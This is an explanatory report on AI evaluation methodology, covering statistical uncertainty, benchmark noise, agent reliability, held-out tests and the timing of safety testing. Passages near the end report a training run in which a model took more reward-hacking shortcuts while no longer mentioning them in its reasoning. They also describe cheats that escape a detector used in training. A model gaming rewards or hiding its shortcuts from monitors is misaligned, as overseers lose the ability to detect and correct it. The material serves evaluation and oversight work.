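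Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found that testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. The study also compared six small published models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable method. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, was 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033. A ranking that depends on such a small margin should not be treated as settled.

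The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection against false positives. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. When Chandrahas analysed the MMLU scores of nine models, the correction covered all 36 pairs, not just the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking, because readers of a published ranking may compare any two models.

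Correcting for multiple comparisons makes each test stricter, so more real differences are missed. This may be the wrong choice for an evaluator who is checking ten kinds of harmful behaviour after an update and would much rather investigate a false alarm than overlook a real change. One solution is to treat uncorrected results as provisional and test each one again on new questions.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

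A standard error also depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance on only the questions in the test or on a wider set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. It defines generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark, including similar ones that nobody has written.

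Suppose a model always solves the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. But another 100 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points and could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

Benchmark accuracy is the right measure if the benchmark questions are the whole job, for example if a company needs a model to fill in 100 particular forms. Most claims about ability are broader and need generalized accuracy, which extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. It does not show how well the model would do in ordinary work, which may be quite different.

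Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual exam. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that the usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark, even though the evidence is too weak to conclude that one would do better on similar questions.

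They also recommend a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, p is the probability of a right answer and:

log[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

If a model has an 80% chance of answering one question correctly, its chance on a question one unit harder is about 60%. The method treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a wider range of possible difficulties. An evaluator can average over that range to estimate how the model would do on new questions.

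This approach often gives narrower intervals than a simple average, but it depends on more assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. If these assumptions are badly wrong, the narrow intervals will be misleading. Evaluators can check some of them against the data, and these checks may reveal faults in the benchmark.

The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. The method also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables task, their answers to the same question were more consistent,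 but their performance varied more between questions.

### Variation from graders, prompts and scaffolds

Most published confidence intervals leave out the effects of the evaluator's choices, such as which model grades the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these effects in tests of safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of grader and prompt.

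In the safety test, three AI graders judged 141 responses from four models. Differences between the graders, including their disagreements about particular responses and their reactions to the prompt's wording, accounted for 73% of the variance. Messing projected that using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

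Adding more items does not solve this problem and can make the interval less trustworthy. Messing had AI graders judge answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With one grader and one prompt, nominal 95% intervals contained the average result across all the graders and prompts only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. As the sample grew, the interval narrowed around the result for that one grader and prompt.

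Some evaluations have a smaller hidden error. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing's intervals also assume that the evaluator wants a conclusion that would hold with other graders. They are too wide for a claim about only the graders actually used.

Evaluating an agent also involves choosing a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, calculates its intervals only from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for every pair.

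*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) studied the same problem across 22 benchmarks. It rated the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in scores reflect only real differences between what is being ranked. Rankings of complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models benefit more than others from a given scaffold. A company buying a complete agent can therefore trust these rankings more than a researcher who wants to know which model is best can.

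Their formula shows why adding tasks may not help:

Reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/a + E/(ta))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T reflects how models' relative performance varies between tasks, S reflects how it varies between scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. The number of tasks in the benchmark is t, and the number of scaffolds is a. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ta) but leaves S/a unchanged. If S is as large as M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks it has.

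Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. For ranking models across many kinds of work, they estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates of scaffold effects are rough because six of the nine main benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds and the other three from three.

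### Why average accuracy can hide unreliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, what happens when a customer rephrases a request, and how much damage a failure does. An agent's average accuracy shows none of these. The study extends the Princeton group's preliminary work to 15 models, including some released in 2026. Its twelve measures, grouped under four headings, draw on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

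| Property | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time? | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | Ask it to rate its confidence after each task |
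| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how seriously? | Have a language model check the transcripts |

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if four runs out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs are also rather few, because a task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 but would average 0.2 by chance.

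The earlier finding that reliability lags behind accuracy still held for the newer models. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks in τ-bench, where the group used only the 26 tasks without known errors, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in different orders. They handled most technical faults well, but many did worse when the group only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

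Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models were worse at it. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is accurate on average, but its confidence does not help the user decide which results to check.

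Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could conceal rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. They also argue that an agent working alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person checks. An agent with 90% accuracy would finish 20 independent tasks without an error only about 12% of the time. That accuracy may be acceptable for a programmer's assistant but not for a system that issues refunds unsupervised.

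The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and its overall score depends on how the group weighted the measures. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than it does about how reliable agents are in general.

### From a score to a claim

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble those the model will meet in use, and success must carry over to inputs outside the test. An evaluator can meet the first condition by adding questions, but the other two depend on how well the test represents real use.

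A high score on a capability test supports the claim that the model can do similar tasks with the same tools and settings, provided the evaluator has ruled out contamination, cheating and faulty grading. For example, if a model repeatedly breaks into well-built practice networks by legitimate means, that is strong evidence that it has some ability to attack networks. It is much weaker evidence that the model would succeed every time or against very different targets.

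**A low score** is evidence that the model did badly under this protocol. To conclude that it lacks the ability, an evaluator also needs evidence that the tasks were solvable, the tools worked, the model tried, and better elicitation would not have helped. If a model solves five out of 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, but a broken tool could have lowered the score by far more than that. A low score is stronger evidence of inability if a comparable model succeeds under the same protocol and several serious attempts at elicitation make little difference.

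**Zero failures** in a test of safeguards or behaviour do not establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 people. The bound can still allow many failures once a model has millions of users:

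| Independent trials with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 520 | 0.58% | 5,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator would have noticed every failure. If a grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. The rule also assumes independent trials. An evaluator who tries 100 prompts 30 times each has made 3,000 attempts, but if each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, only 100 of those trials are independent. The bound is then 3% instead of 0.1%.

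For this reason, the zero results that developers publish are often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined examples from several companies. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts. In a report on Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from five to 30, depending on the challenge. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even harder to interpret, because it may be a small rate rounded down. The paper looked specifically for zero or near-zero results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

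Kaur asks how far clean results should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 independent prompts with no harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%. A test of this size therefore provides useful evidence about fairly common harms but little about rare ones.

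One harmful answer in a large test can be evidence that harm is rare. If the model answered 1% of prompts harmfully, the evaluator would expect about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for a rate below 1%. But a single harmful answer that others can reproduce proves that the model can produce it, however many other answers are harmless. For the worst harms, that capability may be what the developer most needs to know about.

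More discriminating tests can help where more prompts would not. In Kaur's illustration, a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A red team that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no such evidence. These percentages are hypothetical, and evaluators rarely know the real ones, but they could estimate them by trying the same methods on models they have deliberately made safer or less safe.

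A finding of no difference needs similar care. Kaplan recommends first comparing a model with itself, to see how much two sets of answers differ by chance, and then reporting how large a change the test could have missed. An evaluator who wants to claim that an update made no meaningful difference should decide before the test how large a difference would be meaningful. If the limit is two points either way, an interval from −1 to +3 does not support the claim, even though it includes zero.

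The conclusion also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained versions of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved the same in the tests as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. Passing the tests with reasoning on therefore would not have shown how the model would behave for a customer who turned reasoning off to save money.

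## Using evaluations to steer training

A developer can rarely afford to train a full-sized model more than once or twice, so it chooses data, architecture and training methods by comparing small trial models. These comparisons are useful only if the option that performs best at small scale would also perform best at full scale.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines why some benchmarks are better guides for steering training than others. The study ran 30 benchmarks on 465 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

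### Choosing data and predicting scores

The simplest way to choose between two data sets is to train a small model on each and keep the data set whose model scores higher. Heineman and colleagues tested this method on 25 data sets, using models of 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict how the data sets would rank with billion-parameter models. They measured decision accuracy, the share of the 300 possible pairs of data sets that came out in the same order with the small and large models. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

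Developers also use small models to predict a large model's score, by fitting a scaling law to the small models' results. The version that Heineman and colleagues used starts with the loss, L, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other values on the right-hand side from the small models. A second, S-shaped curve converts the loss into a benchmark score. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and expressed each error as a percentage of the true score.

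### Signal and noise

A benchmark is useful for choosing between options if it separates models clearly and its scores do not jump around during training. Heineman and colleagues call these properties high signal and low noise, and define them as follows:

Signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

Noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / mean of those scores

Signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

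The signal comes from the final checkpoints of different models trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise comes from successive checkpoints of one model near the end of training, when real improvement is slow.

A model's score varies between checkpoints, and it would also change if the developer trained the model again with a different random starting point or the data in a different order. Measuring this second kind of noise directly is expensive because it takes many training runs. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters to see whether they could avoid that expense, and found that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. Developers can therefore use checkpoint noise as an inexpensive substitute for measuring the noise between runs.

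The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it. For scaling laws, noise in the large model's scores explained about 43% of the variation in prediction error. Noise also makes it harder to judge how good a prediction is. A prediction within 2% of the true score may be lucky if that score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next.

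The "large" models in the ranking experiment had only a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The experiment shows that the ratio is useful up to that size, but developers who extrapolate much further need their own evidence.

### An example in which noise hides the better option

A developer might train one small model on data mix A and another on mix B, then test the last five checkpoints of each on a set of math problems.

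| Checkpoint | Mix A | Mix B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 13% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 (final) | 12% | 11% |
| Mean | 11% | 12% |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

A developer would choose A based on the final checkpoints alone, but B based on the average of all five. The gap is one point in both cases. The signal is 1/11.5, or 0.087, which is smaller than the noise of about 0.138, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.63.

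If B is better by one point and the noise at each checkpoint is independent, a developer who compares the final checkpoints would choose the wrong mix about 33% of the time. Comparing five-checkpoint averages would reduce that to about 16%. Averaging cannot remove luck that affects a whole run, such as a good random start, so if the choice is important, the developer should repeat the runs or find a better measure.

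Real benchmarks can be this noisy. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues found signal-to-noise ratios of 0.88 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 0.91 on a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark. In each case, the noise was larger than the gap between the best and worst of at least eight models. At seven billion parameters, the ratios were 5.1 and 4.5, because the models had become good enough for the problems to distinguish them. The ratio for HellaSwag, an easier test of everyday situations, fell from 39.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 32 billion. Developers therefore need to reconsider which benchmarks they use as their models grow.

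### Three ways to reduce the noise

The most effective remedy is often to replace accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer:

Bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If a model gives the correct four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, it scores 1 bit per byte. If further training raises the probability to 1/4, the score improves to 0.5. Accuracy may stay at zero, because the model may still give a wrong answer a higher probability.

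Changing to this measure raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It also raised decision accuracy on MATH from 51%, no better than guessing, to 90% when Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to rank data sets. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of all benchmarks, and scaling-law error fell on 73%. There were exceptions, such as SQuAD, a reading test on which the prediction error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

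Like other scores based on probabilities, bits per byte can overstate how well a model would do when writing its own answers. Training on data written in the benchmark's style may also improve the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

Averaging the scores of several checkpoints is simpler. It raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3% and reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30.

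A developer can also drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The method may also remove some bad questions, since ten of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But dropping subjects changes what the benchmark covers, so a developer who needs to know about law should keep the law questions even if they are noisy.

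Adding questions to a benchmark does not reliably improve the decisions developers base on it. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, led to better decisions than the full MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions.

### How the test setup changes the choice

The same benchmark questions can favour different training data under different protocols. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six two-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different collection of Norwegian text. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, ranked first under one protocol and last under another, while the models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.6 and agreed on the order of only three of the 15 pairs of models.

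The two setups differed in several ways, and a developer could have defended either. One measured accuracy without showing the model the possible answers, while the other listed them with letters and measured the probability the model assigned to the right one.

Qian and colleagues then compared evaluation setups on 26 models and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, were well above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Scoring models by the probability of the correct answer worked better than other measures in 93% of comparisons. Five solved examples worked better than none, and several prompts worked better than one. Leaving the possible answers out of the prompt worked best, which matches OpenEvals' advice for small trial models.

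Some of these advantages shrank in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Answer probability was the better measure in only 63% of comparisons, while accuracy was better in 37%, up from 6%. Three models are too few to show exactly when a developer should switch from answer probability to accuracy.

A setup can also give steady scores without identifying the best data, since it may consistently measure something too narrow. Qian and colleagues had no independent way to establish which Norwegian collection was better. The reversal is still a good reason to settle on a setup before seeing how the options rank.

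### Testing a change at several sizes

*Every Activation Boosted* (Ling Team, 2025) describes how the developer Inclusion AI tries to reduce noise in the training runs themselves. To test a proposed change to its Ling 2.0 models, the team uses a "wind tunnel" in which it trains five models, from 500 million to eight billion parameters, with and without the change. Formulas from earlier experiments set the amount of data, the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) and the number of examples in each update. This prevents a change from looking good only because the settings happened to suit it.

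The team compares training loss, which is smoother than benchmark accuracy, and says it can predict the final loss to within 0.01. The five runs use 35% as much compute in total as its previous method, which trained one model with 16 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). Unlike a single run, the five sizes also show whether an improvement grows or fades with scale.

The team used similar scaling experiments to choose its architecture. In most layers of a Ling 2.0 model, each token passes through only nine of 257 specialised parts, called experts. The formulas predicted that this design would need less than a seventh of the computing an ordinary model needs for the same performance, and the team reports that results from the finished models confirmed this.

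Lower loss does not guarantee that a model will be better at a particular task. So the team also trained models with about a billion parameters on its programming and mathematics data and tested them on ordinary benchmarks.

### Monitoring the full run

A developer who tests checkpoints during the full run needs to know how much scores normally vary in order to interpret a drop. Heineman and colleagues saw scores on ARC Challenge, a harder version of ARC Easy, vary by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. A one-point fall on such a test is no reason to stop a run, but a fall that persists over several checkpoints and appears on related benchmarks deserves investigation.

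The best questions for this monitoring change as the model improves. Early in training it fails nearly all the hard ones, and later it passes nearly all the easy ones, so neither kind reveals much. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapt the questions to the model, as some computerised exams do for students. They first estimate two properties of each question from the results of 102 other models. Its difficulty is b, and its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a model with ability θ:

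p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Information = a² × p × (1 − p)

p is the chance of a correct answer, and the information is greatest when p is 50%. If a is 1, a question that matches the model's ability has an information value of 0.25, while a question three units above that ability has a value of only 0.045. The program gives the model the most informative question, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and repeats.

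Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on the training runs of six models. With 100 random questions scored by accuracy, the total up-and-down movement in scores averaged about 20 times the net improvement over the run. With 100 adapted questions, it averaged about six times. The adapted questions also predicted rankings on a related benchmark better than the random ones did. Adapted sets of 100 MMLU questions averaged 0.01 questions with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.75 in random sets, because faulty questions are usually poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

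The method depends on having results from comparable models. If a new model is better than all of them, the program cannot estimate how hard the remaining questions are, so developers of the strongest models have to keep updating the estimates. Because models are given different questions, evaluators must also compare estimated abilities instead of percentages of correct answers.

Testing a checkpoint in the middle of a run may also understate what the finished model could do, because developers usually improve the model by lowering the learning rate towards the end. The Ling Team instead keeps the rate constant and averages the weights of several checkpoints. Averaging four checkpoints equally scales the three updates between them to three-quarters, half and a quarter of their full size, as if the learning rate had been falling. The team found that this improved scores by one to two points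 over the usual method. It also lets a developer test something close to a finished model without ending the run.

### Regression tests during post-training

Post-training aims to improve particular abilities or behaviours, but it can make others worse. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, may also make it refuse harmless ones. Developers check for this by running regression tests, a fixed set of evaluations, after each update. A useful set covers the abilities that customers rely on, behaviours that earlier training was meant to correct, and cases based on past failures.

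Suppose the old version of a model passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the new version passes 895, failing 40 that the old one passed and passing 35 that the old one failed. The half-point drop has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the average gives little reason for concern. The 40 new failures might still matter a great deal if 30 of them involve the same tool. The developer should read them and rerun the old version to learn how many results change by chance.

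Developers should decide in advance how large a drop in score in each area would block an update. Otherwise, a team that has spent weeks on an improvement will be tempted to explain away a drop. A single limit on the average score would let a large gain in programming hide a loss elsewhere.

Regression tests show that a behaviour has changed but not which part of training changed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly. If developers can identify the pressure behind a bad behaviour, they can change the reward that causes it instead of training against the behaviour itself.

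### Why a measure loses value when training optimises it

Every measure has some error, and optimising for a measure favours outputs whose scores are much too high. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose a grader's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the score rises by 2.5 on average, but quality rises by only 1.25. The other half of the apparent improvement is error, even though nobody is trying to fool the grader.

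Training can make an evaluation's flaws worse because it changes what the model produces. If a grader favours long answers, the model learns to write longer ones. If a program can pass its tests without doing the task, training may reward such programs too. The developer then sees a rising score while the quality it cares about stays the same or falls.

Google found a clear example of this when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

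| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the number that went unmentioned in the written reasoning roughly quadrupled.

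When Google hid the reasoning from the scoring in a comparable run, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in another model. It is still reasonable for developers to penalise a shortcut if they can detect it in the solution, but penalising its mention removes evidence they could have used to find it.

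### Keeping some evaluations out of reach

A developer can protect an evaluation by keeping it away from the people and programs that shape the model. Preventing contamination of the training data is not enough, because a team can also overfit to the evaluation by repeatedly choosing the data, settings or checkpoint that scores best on it, or by writing new training examples that resemble the items the model failed. The score then gradually becomes a worse guide to performance on anything else.

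The same problem affects tools that detect bad behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and a detector catches 80 of them. If training penalises what the detector catches, the number of detected cheats may fall to zero while the number of undetected cheats stays at 20 or rises. A second detector that the developer never used in training might catch the cheats that the first one misses.

One practical arrangement is to divide evaluations into three groups:

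- **Open tests:** the training team sees the items, transcripts and scores, and uses them every day.
- **Limited tests:** a separate team runs them on serious candidates and reports only broad results.
- **Closed tests:** the separate team runs them once or twice, shortly before a major decision, and the training team never sees the items.

The closed group might include some of the safety tests that developers run at fixed points. It should also include new tests, because old ones cover only what somebody thought to measure. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist.

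This protection has drawbacks. A training team that learns only that its model failed cannot easily fix the problem, and may waste weeks looking for the cause. Faults in secret items are also harder to find, and dividing the questions between groups makes each result less precise. A small developer may not have enough staff for a separate evaluation team.

If the separate team reports a result from a secret test and the developer retrains the model until it passes, the test has helped to choose the model. Later scores are then weaker evidence than the first, and the developer should replace the test. For a serious failure, it may be better to show the training team the transcripts and give up the test than to leave them guessing.

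## Timing safety evaluations and acting on the results

A safety evaluation can inform a decision only if its results arrive before someone has to make it. Because harm can begin during testing or internal use, tests run just before release come too late for some decisions. A developer therefore needs a schedule of tests and a rule for what to do with each result.

### A schedule of safety tests

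| Time | What tests can catch | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (a forecast) | The need for safeguards that take months to build | Abilities that appear unexpectedly |
| At checkpoints | Abilities that grow faster than forecast, and bad behaviour that training is reinforcing | The effects of later training and better tools |
| Before employees use the model | Harmful actions with the tools and permissions that staff will give it | Failures that appear only in long or unusual work |
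| Before release, on the final version | The effects of late changes, and weak safeguards | Rare failures and new kinds of attack |
| After release or a material change | Problems that depend on real users, new tools or new attacks | Harm that happens before anyone notices |

Scaling laws and the results of earlier models can help a developer estimate what a new model might be able to do by the end of its training, which gives the developer time to prepare. For example, if the model might be able to break into well-defended networks, the developer can improve its own security before training starts. These forecasts are least reliable for abilities that no earlier model had.

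Checkpoint tests show whether a model is ahead of the forecast. They matter most during reinforcement learning, when the model may run code and use tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. A checkpoint can still look safer than the finished model will be, partly because evaluators have had little time to elicit its capabilities.

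Tests before internal use should reflect how employees will work with the model. An employee's agent may be able to reach private code, passwords and the systems that train other models, which a customer's agent normally cannot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff who tried a model trained to work on long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, then built new tests from those failures. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A developer can limit the damage from failures that tests miss by giving a new model to a few employees first, with few permissions and close monitoring.

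Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and any adjustment can change its behaviour. The last tests should therefore use the exact weights, instructions and safeguards that customers will get. Before release, OpenAI uses a method called Deployment Simulation, among others, to build a test from past user conversations. The company does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would still appear about ten times a day in a product that handles ten million messages daily, so the developer has to keep monitoring the model after release.

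A change is material if it could make earlier results misleading. Examples include further training, a new tool, weaker safeguards and permission to work for longer without supervision. People other than the developer can also make a released model more capable by building better software around it, so some tests need repeating even when the developer has changed nothing.

OpenAI now uses several of these methods together. Its *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, Deployment Simulation, and adversarial auditing, which is a form of stress test.

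### When company frameworks require tests

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, policies on how they will identify and control the most severe risks of their models. Early versions tied testing to effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. In May 2024, for example, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

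| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months of post-training improvements (later six) | A report on risk every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| OpenAI | At least every doubling of effective compute | Before the release of new frontier models, and after significant changes; also for some agents used only internally |
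| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Regularly, with no fixed interval |

The later rules come from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's Code of Practice adds its own timing rules.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. Some tests had still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. The company extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

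Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets deadlines for reports but leaves the timing of individual tests more open. Each Risk Report must cover the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, by which time employees may already be using the model.

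OpenAI's framework relies more on events than on dates. According to AINews, the company expanded its automated tests in 2025 because it was updating models more often, and kept slower investigations by experts alongside them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests at the internal stage. (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

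Rules that require testing after certain events can adapt to a sudden advance better than a fixed schedule can, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Usually only the developer can tell whether an unreleased model is "significantly more capable". A developer could combine the two approaches by testing after every significant change and at least once every few months.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks for commitments of this kind, using 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% for the group of criteria that includes continuous monitoring and comparison with thresholds set in advance. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every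 criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying each other.

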